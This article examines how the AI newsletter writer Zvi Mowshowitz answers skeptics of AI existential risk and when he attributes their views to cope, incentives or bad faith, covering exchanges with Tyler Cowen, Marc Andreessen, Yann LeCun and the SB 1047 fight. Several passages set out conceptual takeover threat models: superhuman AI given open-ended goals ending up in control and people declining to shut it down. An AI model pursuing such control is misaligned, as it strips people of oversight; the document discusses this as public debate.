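# Zvi Mowshowitz's charge that AI risk skeptics are coping or arguing in bad faith

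## How the newsletter collects and answers skeptics' arguments

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter about artificial intelligence and the debate over its dangers. He thinks advanced AI could well end human life or human control of the future. Since early 2023 he has collected and answered the arguments of skeptics, meaning people who think this risk is negligible or not worth acting on, whatever they think of AI's other harms. He often also says why he thinks a skeptic made an argument, citing motives such as comfort, money or political strategy. Whether that is fair depends on three easily confused questions: whether the argument is wrong, whether the skeptic believes it, and what caused the belief.

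Before writing about AI, Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally, and he is in its Hall of Fame, according to the podcast Humans of Magic. He also worked as a professional trader and game designer, according to a 2023 biography from the podcast Clearer Thinking. His newsletter regularly covered the Covid pandemic before AI became its main subject, and it now runs to about five posts a week. The podcast Cognitive Revolution calls him the closest thing the field has to "a running chronicle" in the notes to *Pick Your Poison*, his eleventh appearance on the show.

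Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues starkly that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that systems well past that level will pursue goals, very likely the wrong ones, and that a system with the wrong goals and superior abilities would be lethal. Milder versions of the worry are common in the field. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

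Mowshowitz's own estimate of the risk is high but imprecise. In March 2023 he called catastrophe the natural default once AI becomes powerful enough, but added, "I don't have it at 99% or anything". He sounded a little more hopeful in late 2026, when he gave thanks in *AI #196*, his Thanksgiving issue, that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed" (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The weekly issue

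The core of the newsletter is a long weekly roundup. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the 5 November issue, lists thirty sections, from everyday uses of chatbots to jokes. Within a section, Mowshowitz quotes someone, often from a post on X, replies directly underneath, then quotes the next person. Some headings recur for years. "Rhetorical Innovation" covers new ways of making the case for the risk, or of dodging it. "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone" covers the skeptics, but it doesn't appear every week; the 5 November issue omitted it.

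Mowshowitz trims quotations for length and fixes typos, usually without marking the change, and he tells readers to check the original where it matters. His correction policy is important because he judges so many people so quickly. He asks anyone unhappy with how he has stated their views to write to him, and he promises to fix errors online.

### The arguments he answers

Most of the skeptical arguments he deals with fall into five groups. The first is that AI will not become capable enough to be dangerous. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that anyone who expects AI to do only some fixed list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise", since new abilities keep arriving that nobody had considered. Events have weakened this group of arguments more than the others. A week before that issue, he had reported that Anthropic's model Claude, working with Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann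 hypothesis.

In a second group of arguments, skeptics accept that a machine could be capable of hurting people but ask why it would want to. Mowshowitz answers that it need not want to, because somebody will give a powerful system an ambitious, open-ended goal, and control over resources helps with almost any goal. He pointed out in 2023 that people were already building tools to turn GPT, a system that only produced text, into an agent that acts.

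Another skeptical argument is that people could shut a dangerous system down or decline to deploy it in the first place. Mowshowitz mostly responds to the idea of a shutdown by asking who would notice the system, how sure they would be, whether every major government would help, and how long a society that runs on the internet would agree to go without it. He thinks people are saying they won't decline to deploy such systems. He headed one section of a February 2026 issue "People Will Hand Over Power To The AIs" and explained it with the line "They keep telling us they will do this."

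The fourth argument is that earlier panics about technology turned out to be wrong. Mowshowitz agrees about nearly all of that history, and would say the same of fears about many technologies that governments suppressed. He does not conclude that fears about AI are also wrong, because every earlier invention was a tool under human control and a superhuman intelligence would not have to be.

The last group of arguments holds that slowing down would be worse, usually because China would build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replies that a race may determine what a country should do, but has no bearing on how dangerous the AI would be. He also doubts that a deal is impossible, and thinks that assuming so speeds up the race.

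### The reply to Tyler Cowen

The economist Tyler Cowen combined the last two families of arguments in a March 2023 essay on existential risk and the turn in human history. Cowen was an awkward opponent for Mowshowitz, who said they agree on most subjects, including the need for more growth and far less regulation.

Cowen began by observing that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no truly radical change in technology. He expected AI to end at least the second condition soon, and argued that nobody can foresee where changes of that size lead. When the printing press appeared, for example, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or Mao's *Little Red Book*, but he thought anyone replaying history would still choose the press without hesitating. He therefore recommended "radical agnosticism"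 about AI. He considered every specific future unlikely, including extinction, and thought the fact that extinction can be listed among other remote possibilities should not impress anyone much.

Cowen also explained why pessimistic arguments about AI impress people. Destruction is easy to describe, he argued, while it is hard to describe how a complicated world holds together, so the longer people reason from a blank slate, the gloomier they get. He thought the quiet period was ending regardless and China would not wait, so the sensible course was to go ahead with AI and gain some benefit from it. He did not dismiss safety work, and had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

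Mowshowitz quoted the essay a passage at a time and answered each passage. He objected mainly to the word "specific". He said the claim that worried him was about as general as a forecast can be. If people create something smarter and faster than themselves that can copy itself, it will by default end up in control. In his view, that needs no more detail than a forecast, early in the Industrial Revolution, that industrial powers would come to dominate the others. He also used Cowen's other example, fire, to support his own argument. In the myth of Prometheus, the gods forbid fire to humans because humans who have it will one day displace them, which he considered a fairly good long-range prediction.

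Cowen had treated survival as the normal case and doom as a list of odd exceptions, each improbable. Mowshowitz thought a person who really knew nothing could not start from that assumption, because most possible arrangements of matter, and most possible minds with most possible values, contain little that humans care about. He argued that the Earth suits people because human intelligence has been shaping it with no rival. Cowen had anticipated the comparison with boarding a plane that might not land. Mowshowitz said he would refuse to board if he were only 90 percent confident that it would land, and if someone told him that everybody must fly eventually, he would work on air safety. On China, he allowed that there might be no way out and that building AI might be the least bad choice. But he said people making that choice should acknowledge the risk: "Do not pretend the 50% risk is undefined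 and therefore almost zero."

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument on uncertainty. Not knowing whether something is safe is no reason to think it is, and Scott Alexander, replying to the same essay, called this mistake the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. One commenter pointed out that real agnosticism should also make the most extreme pessimists more hopeful. Mowshowitz's argument about the space of possible minds is weaker. Developers train a mind, largely on human writing, rather than picking one at random. A commenter who described himself as an optimist about alignment (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) and put the risk between 0.1 and 10 percent argued that whoever controls the training data has a lot of control over the goals the system develops. The claim that most outcomes are bad therefore depends on how well training works, which is the kind of detail Mowshowitz said his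 case didn't need.

Mowshowitz said very little about Cowen's motives in any of this. He traced the argument to Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, which defends Cowen's philosophical commitment to putting long-run economic growth before nearly everything else.

### Three years later

The skeptics' section of *AI #156 Part 2*, which Mowshowitz published in February 2026, has only one entry. A biographer had asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, whether humanity was ready for the risks of AI, and Huang lost his temper. He said that he had not read Arthur C. Clarke's books and that his company was not Star Trek but "serious people doing serious work". Mowshowitz quoted the outburst and remarked that he already knew Huang was "terrible on AI existential risk". He suggested no motive for Huang's view and answered no argument, though Huang had offered hardly any beyond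 a hint that the worry comes from science fiction.

The entry just above it is about Jason Calacanis, a host of the *All-In* podcast, who had written that he had never seen technologists so concerned. Mowshowitz noted that Calacanis's other public statements showed no such concern, and asked why. He answered with a suspicion and a disclaimer, but no argument: "I presume the usual reasons, but I'm not in the man's head."

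The same issue also contains a long object-level reply, one that addresses what an argument says rather than who makes it or why. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is not a skeptic and whose work did much to make the risk a subject of serious study. Bostrom had written a paper on how much existential risk people now alive should accept for the chance that AI would save them from dying of old age. Mowshowitz objected that the analysis gives future people no weight at all. By that standard, as another critic pointed out, humanity should accept universal infertility in exchange for one extra second of life for everyone living. Mowshowitz also objected to the assumed lifespan of about 1,400 years, which Bostrom got by holding everyone at the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. He then turned from the argument to Bostrom's motives, writing that the assumption "helped him get to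 the answer he wanted". He printed Bostrom's statement that he would not endorse the paper's narrow standpoint all things considered, but still blamed him for a framing that readers were bound to take as an endorsement.

The newsletter's 2023 and 2026 responses differ in large part because Cowen wrote an essay with premises, while Huang shouted at a biographer. But in the Bostrom passage, Mowshowitz comments on motive even after addressing the argument fairly. The comment adds nothing to his case, because whether the 1,400 years are justified doesn't depend on what Bostrom hoped to find.

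### The Crux List

*The Crux List*, a 2023 post, is evidence that Mowshowitz does not put all disagreement down to bad motives. It lists dozens of cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the larger dispute. He chose questions on which he was very unsure or on which other people strongly disagreed with him. He wrote, "There is no compact central disagreement, there are many different ones", and he thought this helped explain why the dispute has been so hard to settle.

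Some of the questions are about values, such as whether a permanent dictatorship would count as a catastrophe, or whether extinction would if it were slow, pleasant and voluntary. When Mowshowitz looked at how people on Twitter judged twenty concrete scenarios, they disagreed sharply about most of them. Other questions are closer to economics or engineering, such as whether property rights would keep protecting humans once machines could coordinate better than humans do, whether extra intelligence stops being useful somewhere near the human level, and whether anything could design working nanotechnology by calculation alone.

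Someone who answers four or five of these differently from Mowshowitz will arrive at a much lower estimate of the risk without being dishonest. Disagreement is therefore poor evidence about a person's sincerity. Mowshowitz himself attributes the disagreements to different instincts, experience and knowledge.

The list is not neutral, though. After the question of whether more intelligence stops helping people past some modest level, Mowshowitz adds "how in the world would that actually work?" He also warns that many questions of the form "how likely is X?" come from "hopeful thinking", in which people start from a good outcome and search backwards for a way to reach it. The list is also in tension with his reply to Cowen, where he called his conclusion robust and hardly affected by the details. If most of the cruxes do matter, the conclusion is less robust than he said. One reader went further,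 arguing that so many unanswerable questions rule out any estimate near zero or near certainty, and that people with hands-on experience of the technology deserve extra deference. Mowshowitz's own "not 99%" is compatible with the first of these claims.

### Five different charges

Mowshowitz accuses his opponents of quite different things. Most often he says only that their argument is bad, which does not question their honesty. He made this criticism of Cowen, and in November 2026 of Alexander, who shares his worry about AI. In the title of his reply, he described Alexander's essay as seeming "Deeply Confused".

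Cope is internet slang for a belief that someone sincerely holds because it comforts them, when the evidence does not support it. In the March 2023 exchange, Cowen wrote that he read nearly all reactions to AI as "copes", from optimists and pessimists alike, and named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of the pessimists. Mowshowitz answered the rest of that passage but did not address the word. He came close to the same charge in February 2026, without using the label, when he discussed the AI companies' plan to have AI systems solve the problem of making AI safe. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody can check such a solution, because human judges will approve whatever fools them. Mowshowitz added that the people in charge are easy to fool "largely because they want to be fooled", then corrected himself, writing "Or at least, they are rather willing to appear to be fooled." He moved from describing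 self-deception to describing pretence, an opposite account of what those people believe, without any new evidence.

Motivated stopping means ending an inquiry as soon as it reaches a welcome answer. It is a narrower fault than motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence more leniently when it favours the conclusion one wants. In these writings, Mowshowitz comes closest to describing motivated stopping in *The Crux List*, with "hopeful thinking", in which a person looks for one path to a good outcome, finds it, and does not ask what would happen by default. He was criticising a way of framing questions and named nobody.

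An incentive explanation traces a view to someone's job, investments or allies. In the February 2026 issue, Mowshowitz described Washington and San Francisco as centres of power whose goals are "centrally to acquire more power and money". People with such incentives can still be completely sincere, since they can come to believe what benefits them.

All these explanations of belief risk what C. S. Lewis called Bulverism, which means explaining why an opponent holds a mistaken view without first showing that it is mistaken. Mowshowitz avoids this with Bostrom, where the objections come first, but not with Calacanis or "the usual reasons."

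Bad faith is the gravest of the charges because it denies sincerity altogether. A person arguing in bad faith makes claims for effect, without believing them or without caring to check them. Mowshowitz used the phrase in the same February issue, after reading a report on anti-AI feeling in Washington. He wrote that "ruthless liars" had convinced many lawmakers that concern about extinction was a marketing stunt, while people who worry about AI safety were defending the industry against false claims about data centres and water. He wondered at what point of "bad faith warfare" a person should stop defending the locally correct answer, and said he was "very much not there". He did not name the liars, so readers cannot check the accusation against anyone's record. When Alexander took up the marketing story that October, he answered it with evidence that counts against it whether or not the people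 who tell it believe it: experts with no company ties are just as worried, and several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

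## Why Mowshowitz thinks many dismissals are not sincere arguments

In March 2023, Mowshowitz answered Cowen's essay passage by passage. In early June, he wrote in *AI #15* that two people he greatly respected had just published arguments that were "remarkably terrible". He had drafted similarly detailed rebuttals of both posts, but deleted them after deciding he was "completely missing the point". He promised to explain the following week what he thought was going on, and said he sympathised if he was right about the cause.

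In his essay "The Dial of Progress", Mowshowitz discussed arguments about AI by Cowen and Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Cowen had responded to an open statement warning that AI could cause extinction, and Andreessen had written more widely about AI's dangers and benefits. Mowshowitz thought both men were highly intelligent and was confident that they meant well, yet he found their arguments "bizarrely poor", so he looked for a reason they might not mind arguing badly.

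### One dial for all progress

Mowshowitz's theory was that Cowen and Andreessen think public debate cannot handle nuance. As he described their view, society in effect has a single dial that sets how much people can build and invent without asking permission, and it governs AI, energy and housing alike. Civilisation prospers when people turn the dial up and dies if they turn it down far enough.

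Someone who believes this might still agree that the ideal policy is freedom with a narrow exception for technology that could kill everyone. But they would expect any attempt to make that exception to fail. The public would hear a warning about extinction as one more complaint about progress. Lawmakers would respond with rules that protect established companies and restrict AI's everyday uses without addressing the real danger, and blocking houses and power plants would also become slightly easier. A person could therefore take the risk seriously and still think that talking about it in public does more harm than good. They would promote progress in whatever way worked, judging arguments by whether they helped that cause rather than by whether they were true. They could still help quietly, as Cowen had by funding safety work.

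People who reason this way use arguments as soldiers, backing or attacking them according to which side they help, whatever their merit. Mowshowitz thought this explained much of what he was seeing, including name-calling, demands for rigour from one side only, and claims that people kept repeating despite well-known rebuttals. It also explained why he had deleted his own replies. He told the host Russ Roberts on EconTalk (2023) that rebutting individual points will not change someone's mind if their position does not rest on those points.

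In the same interview, recorded on 27 June, he described how restrictions spread. Once hairdressers need a licence, for example, people can ask why any other job should be exempt, and needing permission becomes normal. He also explained why believers in the dial might fight hardest over AI. They think they have lost nearly everywhere else, because regulation has slowed most physical industries, while software has stayed fairly free. Restricting AI could end their last hope of growth.

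The essay's best evidence comes from the Covid pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed letting small groups of people choose to be infected under controlled conditions and then isolate. Cowen treated this as much the same as the loose Dutch lockdown. When Hanson objected, Cowen replied, "Only a very blunt set of messages can be sent", and agreed that the public would confuse Hanson's idea with letting the virus run wild. So Cowen had held a one-dial theory about a different subject, but he openly gave it as his reason for rejecting the proposal. The exchange doesn't show that he would hide the same reasoning behind arguments he didn't believe.

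### What he accepts and what he offers

Mowshowitz called the theory incomplete but agreed that the dial "somewhat exists". He would even turn it all the way up with AI attached. He thought that might get everyone killed, but he also expected a richer and more hopeful society to make better decisions about AI, because people with a good future to look forward to are more willing to make sacrifices for it. He would prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else.

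Mowshowitz objected to arguing without caring whether the details are true. He argued that people can survive advanced AI only by finding carefully designed solutions, which is impossible without that care. He also acknowledged that each side thinks the other is cheating. He saw people using nonsense to block attempts to prevent extinction, and he assumed they saw him as knowingly pushing in the wrong direction.

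He then proposed some trades. Both sides could discuss honestly how far the one-dial theory is true. People worried about AI could concentrate on persuading insiders rather than the public, in return for private support. They could ask less often for a slowdown and more for heavy investment in safety, such as Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that developers spend about as much on preventing disaster as on basic capabilities. They could also campaign harder for housing and energy, while Cowen and others stopped arguing about extinction in public. Cowen had already said he was tired of the subject, and Mowshowitz suggested he politely decline to discuss it.

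These trades mostly make sense if the other side privately shares much of Mowshowitz's worry. If Cowen thinks extinction is unlikely, Mowshowitz was asking him to keep quiet about an honest opinion in return for help with zoning. Cowen did reject the diagnosis. Mowshowitz told Roberts that Cowen "thinks that this is not what he is doing" and that the two planned to talk.

Many readers disagreed that the dial exists. One commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that governments had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping the rest of technology. The commenter blamed the worst Covid messages on officials who assumed the public was too stupid for nuance. These officials said masks didn't work when they could have said masks were scarce and hospitals needed them first. Another reader thought the theory was partly self-fulfilling, since there is only one dial if everybody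 acts as though there is.

These are good objections to one-dial politics, but Mowshowitz's explanation requires only that Cowen and Andreessen believe in the dial. More damagingly, a reader who followed Cowen's other work pointed out that he writes with plenty of nuance about immigration and the role of the state, which is odd for someone who thinks nuance is useless. Mowshowitz answered that Cowen feared a backlash on those subjects, and that the theory leaves room for some nuance. With that allowance, it is hard to think of anything Cowen could write that would count against the theory.

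### Other motives

On EconTalk, Mowshowitz gave several ordinary explanations for skeptics' dismissals. He did not think most skeptics were following a plan. They would be much more to blame under some of his explanations than under others.

The mildest explanation is habit. People who think clearly about economics have learned that new regulation is usually a mistake, and Mowshowitz said he would agree with them in almost every case other than AI. Someone who applies that rule to AI is sincere and may just need better evidence.

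He said some of these people never give the arguments a proper hearing, which is closer to motivated stopping. In *SB 1047*, a 2024 post on a California AI bill, he accused The Economist of laziness rather than pretence, because its editorial called belief in catastrophic harm "quasi-religious" without offering an argument and then used the label to dismiss the bill.

Another explanation is that people find these dismissals comforting. Mowshowitz told Roberts that people look for a plausible story in which everything turns out fine, and then believe it. He made the same point more harshly in February 2026, when he described people who "want to be fooled." People who comfort themselves this way are not lying, though they are at fault for not noticing that they are doing it.

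An organisation can pay to promote an argument that its employees sincerely believe, so a charge of bad faith may not apply to everyone involved. In autumn 2025, Mowshowitz's *AI #138 Part 2* quoted a report that an industry group had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 online ads about California politics. Over two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, a state bill that the group said would keep useful tools out of classrooms. Mowshowitz had also said that AB 1064 seemed like a bad idea. The group's spending explains why Californians saw the ads but has no bearing on whether the bill was good.

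Roberts suggested group loyalty as an explanation, and wondered whether he might side with Cowen and Andreessen because he wanted to belong with people who favour progress. Mowshowitz was doubtful. In 2023, surveys found almost no partisan split over AI, and many of the people who had worried about extinction longest shared Cowen's views on economics. That changed in the next few years. In July 2025, after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, Mowshowitz's *AI #123* included a section on the "Tech right versus populist right". That November, in *AI #141*, he said that attempts to blame "AI safety" or effective altruism for events at OpenAI were "almost entirely scapegoating". Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, and many of its members fund work on AI risk. Loyalty can produce sincere beliefs as well as convenient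 ones, so attributing a view to loyalty does not by itself mean calling it dishonest.

Of these explanations, only the dial in its original form is an accusation of bad faith, and Mowshowitz softened it within weeks. He told Roberts that it was an open question how much of the behaviour was conscious, and that he didn't mean to imply that anyone had ill motives. But a person who follows the strategy without knowing it is just biased in favour of technology. A commenter on his site had already suggested this simpler explanation, that Cowen and especially Andreessen were doing "normal motivated reasoning" and had settled on a conclusion long before they looked at the arguments in detail. This seems more likely than the dial, because it explains the same bad arguments without requiring either man to hold a secret opinion.

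### From essays to campaigns

Even in the conciliatory 2023 essay, Mowshowitz called the arguments themselves "obvious nonsense". But he told Roberts at the time that "everybody involved wants the best outcomes for everyone", except a few who openly say they don't. By February 2026 he was writing about "ruthless liars" in Washington.

The fight over SB 1047, a bill to regulate catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, came in between. Fortune (2024) listed a16z, the startup investor Y Combinator, much of Big Tech and several famous researchers among the bill's critics. They said the bill was vague, and that regulating models rather than their uses left companies unsure how to comply. In a16z's *SB 1047*, an interview about the bill, Anjney Midha said lawmakers were preoccupied with "entirely non-existent concerns". Some critics attacked the supporters' affiliations instead. Garry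 Tan, who runs Y Combinator, responded to a list of groups backing the bill with "EA just doing EA things".

Mowshowitz responded by reading the bill and writing a long set of answers to common questions about it. According to Scott Alexander's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he found that the bill was pretty good and had sounded bad because people were misrepresenting it. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) also listed false claims about how sure developers had to be of a model's safety, what counted as perjury, how far a "kill switch" requirement reached, and which developers the bill covered. The governor vetoed the bill, which Mowshowitz covered in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024). In his post-mortem, *SB 1047*, Alexander called a16z's campaign "confrontational, and dishonest", though he thought the firm was only one of several major opponents.

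Mowshowitz's tone toward people did harden, but the politics had also become harsher. In 2023 he was writing about an economist he admired. By 2026 he was also covering professional lobbying, and readers of *AI #157* were discussing attack ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote a state AI safety law. Accusing a lobbyist of dishonesty for misstating a bill's contents takes less guesswork than accusing an essayist writing about the distant future, because the bill can be checked. Mowshowitz also criticized the other side of the argument. In *AI #156 Part 2* he noted that people really hate AI, and added, "Alas, it is mostly for the wrong reasons."

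### Telling pretence from error

A bad argument is weak evidence of insincerity, because sincere people often make bad arguments. Better evidence would be behaviour that is much more common among people arguing for effect than among people who are sincerely mistaken.

The clearest example is repeating a claim after accepting that it is false. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden that the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining how an AI model reaches its outputs, had been "resolved". A senior researcher on that problem at Google DeepMind called this "massively against the scientific consensus". According to *Lies and deception*, a hostile article about the firm's SB 1047 campaign, the a16z partner Martin Casado retracted the claim but still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter profile months later. The article calls the original claim a lie, but Casado may have believed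 it at first. Leaving it up after retracting it is harder to excuse, and at the least suggests that he didn't much care whether readers were misled.

The same test is less reliable when a claim is a prediction. In a LessWrong discussion of SB 1047, a commenter refused to assume that California's supreme court would read the bill as written, and expected it to rule in whatever way was politically convenient. Someone with that view of courts might sincerely describe the bill as far broader than its text. Another commenter expected the new regulator to push AI companies toward censoring misinformation, and other participants suggested a bet. When the commenter wrote out terms, someone pointed out that they were much weaker than the original claim. Offering a bet is a useful test because people tend to drop claims they made only for effect, and someone who accepts probably means what they said.

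Mowshowitz also complained about demands for rigour. Cowen wanted a formal model of AI risk, comparable to climate models with their dozens of inputs. Mowshowitz told Roberts he had put about a week's work into the problem, but people reject the argument at so many different steps that he would need 40 models. He offered to model any specific assumptions Cowen gave him. Cowen was himself optimistic that people could live with AIs roughly as dogs live with people, and Mowshowitz wanted him to think harder about why that arrangement would last. The double standard is real, but it has an honest explanation, since anyone who thinks the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict a technology will ask more of them. Cowen's response to a model built on his own assumptions would have been better evidence of his sincerity than his request for a model.

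Mowshowitz read too much into Andreessen's refusal to answer a critic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a careful point-by-point reply to Andreessen's essay, and Andreessen blocked him on Twitter almost immediately. "That tells me what I need to know", Mowshowitz said. Blocking a critic suggests that someone doesn't want to argue, but people with sincere beliefs do it too.

Andreessen's record on other subjects can also help explain his dismissal of AI risk. One LessWrong commenter argued that there was nothing special to explain, because Andreessen "just consistently makes badly-reasoned statements". The commenter's main example was Web3, a set of internet services built on cryptocurrency. Andreessen could not describe one convincing use for it, though his firm had invested billions in the field. Another reader replied that one example from outside AI proves little, and a third thought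 Andreessen was advertising to startups and investors, who might avoid a fund that wanted its own industry regulated. Someone else asked how a believer in the dial could oppose new housing near his own home, as Andreessen reportedly had. That is a serious problem for the theory, because housing is one of the main things the dial is supposed to control.

Hanson is an example of someone who sincerely holds the most pro-progress position. He openly expects machines, which he regards as our descendants, to replace biological humans. Mowshowitz at first described this as expecting human extinction. When Hanson objected in the comments, Mowshowitz apologised for not checking with him and changed the wording, though Hanson thought the new version still overstated how different the machines' values would be. They disagree largely about what counts as a good future, which evidence about motives would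 not settle.

The most direct evidence for the dial theory would be a private admission. One reader of the essay had tried and failed to get an intelligent one-dialist to explain, off the record, what they were doing and why, and asked whether anyone had ever succeeded. Mowshowitz said that Cowen was more direct and far more helpful in person, but he did not report an admission.

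## The charge applied to LeCun, Andreessen and the accelerationists

In April 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter about whether smarter-than-human machines threaten humanity. LeCun had won a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to invent deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Mowshowitz preserved the exchange and told readers that, whatever they thought of Yudkowsky, they must recognise that LeCun "is acting in bad faith and failing to make valid arguments". Most of Mowshowitz's evidence concerned the second charge, that LeCun's arguments were invalid.

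### What LeCun argued

LeCun thought machines would try to dominate people only if somebody designed them to, and said "we will obviously design them to not do so". He argued that people wouldn't deploy such systems if nobody found a way to make them safe. Until someone had a halfway credible design, he said, the debate was about the sex of angels. He also pointed to companies, which can do things no single person can and which the law controls.

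The best version of this view treats safety as engineering. LeCun had sketched an architecture for human-level AI. A LessWrong commenter who thought other readers were being uncharitable quoted Ivan Vendrov's account of what safety work on that architecture would look like. Engineers can understand and debug the parts of a self-driving car one at a time. The hard part is how they interact with each other and with the road, which takes enormous amounts of testing. On this view, AI would become safe much as aviation did. LeCun acknowledged that there was a problem to solve, writing elsewhere that alignment would be "manageable & less difficult than many have claimed".

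Today's strongest systems are language models rather than systems of LeCun's design. They learn mainly by predicting text, and their inner workings don't divide into neat components, so his confidence about his own design doesn't apply to them.

His comparison with companies is weaker still. Mowshowitz repeated Daniel Eth's point that the East India Company, one of the first large corporations, acquired armies and took over a good part of the world. Commenters added that regulators mostly correct companies after they do damage, and that this works only because no company has yet made a mistake that killed everyone.

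Mowshowitz called the corporate-law argument "Obvious Nonsense" and wrote that surely no person would think it left nothing to worry about. With the second remark he went from accusing LeCun of error to accusing him of bad faith, which doesn't follow. Eminent scientists can sincerely believe weak arguments, particularly about what their own inventions will do, and Mowshowitz gave no example of LeCun contradicting the argument elsewhere.

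### The "zero threat" line

The post originally said, with a link to a tweet, that LeCun thought smarter-than-human AI posed zero threat. A commenter pointed out that the tweet neither said nor implied this. Mowshowitz replied that he believed he had seen LeCun express the view several times over the months, but would edit the line so it didn't distract from the main point. The introduction now says LeCun considers it "dangerously irresponsible" to talk about such AI as an existential threat, but a later passage still paraphrases him as saying that superintelligent beings "will pose zero risk to humanity because we have corporate law".

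Mowshowitz read him this way because, if the worst that can happen is that people fail to make the systems safe and so don't deploy them, then nothing terrible can happen. The commenter agreed that the remark suggested an unreasonably low estimate of the risk, but thought there was an important difference between "there is no threat" and "we will see the threat and stop". Someone who holds the second view should support measuring the danger and building institutions able to slow down. The dispute is then about how much warning people would get and whether a company like Meta would stop. Mowshowitz himself listed cruxes of this kind, but his paraphrase obscured them.

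LeCun was careless about other people's views too. He told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, believed AI would kill everyone with any significant probability. Aaronson replied by quoting Bengio's warning about uses "catastrophic to society" and Hinton's remark that extinction was "not inconceivable". LeCun then narrowed his claim, saying Bengio feared political, economic and environmental disruption and probably not a sudden runaway. This looks like motivated reasoning, because the misreading suited him and a person arguing purely for effect would have had little reason to give ground.

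Readers offered many other explanations. One called LeCun a troll. Another guessed that he wasn't trying very hard because he thought he outranked his opponents. Several cited Upton Sinclair's remark that people rarely grasp a point if their salary depends on missing it, and one supposed that LeCun wrote with Meta's personnel department in mind. Someone else replied that an employee who wasn't free to speak could keep quiet, and that Meta surely hadn't told him how much time to spend ridiculing people on Twitter. All these theories fit the same few tweets, so no one can tell from the tweets which is right.

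A later commenter proposed a kinder explanation. Many people imagine that a clever machine would want power because clever people do, and LeCun may have thought it more urgent to correct them than to answer specialists. He may also have worried that he would lose the political argument if he focused on the specialists' best points. This would explain much of his public commentary, but it explains the April exchange less well, because there he was answering Yudkowsky, who doesn't hold the popular view. Another reader doubted that LeCun was holding anything back and thought he just regarded the worry as fringe extremism.

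Mowshowitz ended his post by pledging to stop covering LeCun unless LeCun's views changed substantially or his actions became far more important. In the comments he added an exception for "actual things happening" and asked readers to call him out if he slipped, "which I might". These exceptions were wide enough that they would have let him write about LeCun signing a letter to President Biden that November or leaving Meta two years later.

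### LeCun after Meta

A financial interest in AI evidently doesn't determine what someone will say about it, though it was an easy explanation for LeCun's views while he worked at Meta. When he dismissed the idea of AI threatening people as "complete B.S.", PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* remarked that this was the attitude to expect from a company with "so much skin in the AI game". But the heads of several rival companies had just as much at stake and said publicly that AI might cause extinction.

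LeCun's departure, which he announced in late 2025, is a better test. If his salary had produced his opinion, the opinion should have softened once the salary stopped, but it didn't. According to Belshaw (2026), he argued in a keynote at a United Nations open source event in June 2026 that people were using exaggerated fears about AI to lobby for rules that would suppress open source models. He compared restricting access to AI with restricting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

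LeCun's departure isn't a clean test, because he moved from one AI company to another. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that his startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, was in fundraising talks at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion before it had launched. He therefore still has a financial stake in AI, and a long public record that would be embarrassing to reverse. But the way he left is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was an employee repeating the company line. He told interviewers that staying had become "politically difficult", according to The Decoder, and his new company is betting on an alternative to language models. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic who calls him "not a savory character", mostly took his side over the departure and saw both arrogance and a commitment to science in it. LeCun's record suggests that he is overconfident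 more than that he is pretending to believe what he says.

LeCun's forecasts about language models have held up poorly. The post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* begins with his claim that models that write one word at a time are not the route to superhuman intelligence. In an April 2026 lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost no AI systems then acting in the world could predict the outcome of their actions. That November, Mowshowitz reported the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude, a language model, and Levent Alpoge. Such a proof would be very hard for a system that cannot predict where its next step leads. LeCun could answer that he means the physical world, which his company's models are supposed to learn about from video. That narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is much less reassuring to anyone worried about what language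 models can already do.

None of this shows that LeCun was insincere. He promoted the same alternative while he was at Meta and then left to build it, which people don't usually do for a claim they made only for effect. The forecast was also never much of a safety argument, because he expects human-level AI to arrive by a different route. In the Brown lecture, he said that systems acting without foresight "might be dangerous".

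### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, was one of the two pieces that led Mowshowitz to delete his rebuttals and propose the one-dial theory. Andreessen argued that AI is code that people build, own and control, and that it has no reason to want anyone dead because evolution never shaped it to fight for survival. He also complained that people who fear extinction offer no testable hypothesis and never say what evidence would change their minds.

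The complaint about testing deserves an answer, since a theory of doom that fits every observation is worth little, but the same complaint applies equally to confident forecasts of safety. The argument about evolution misses the usual worry, which is about the ambitious goals people give machines and doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

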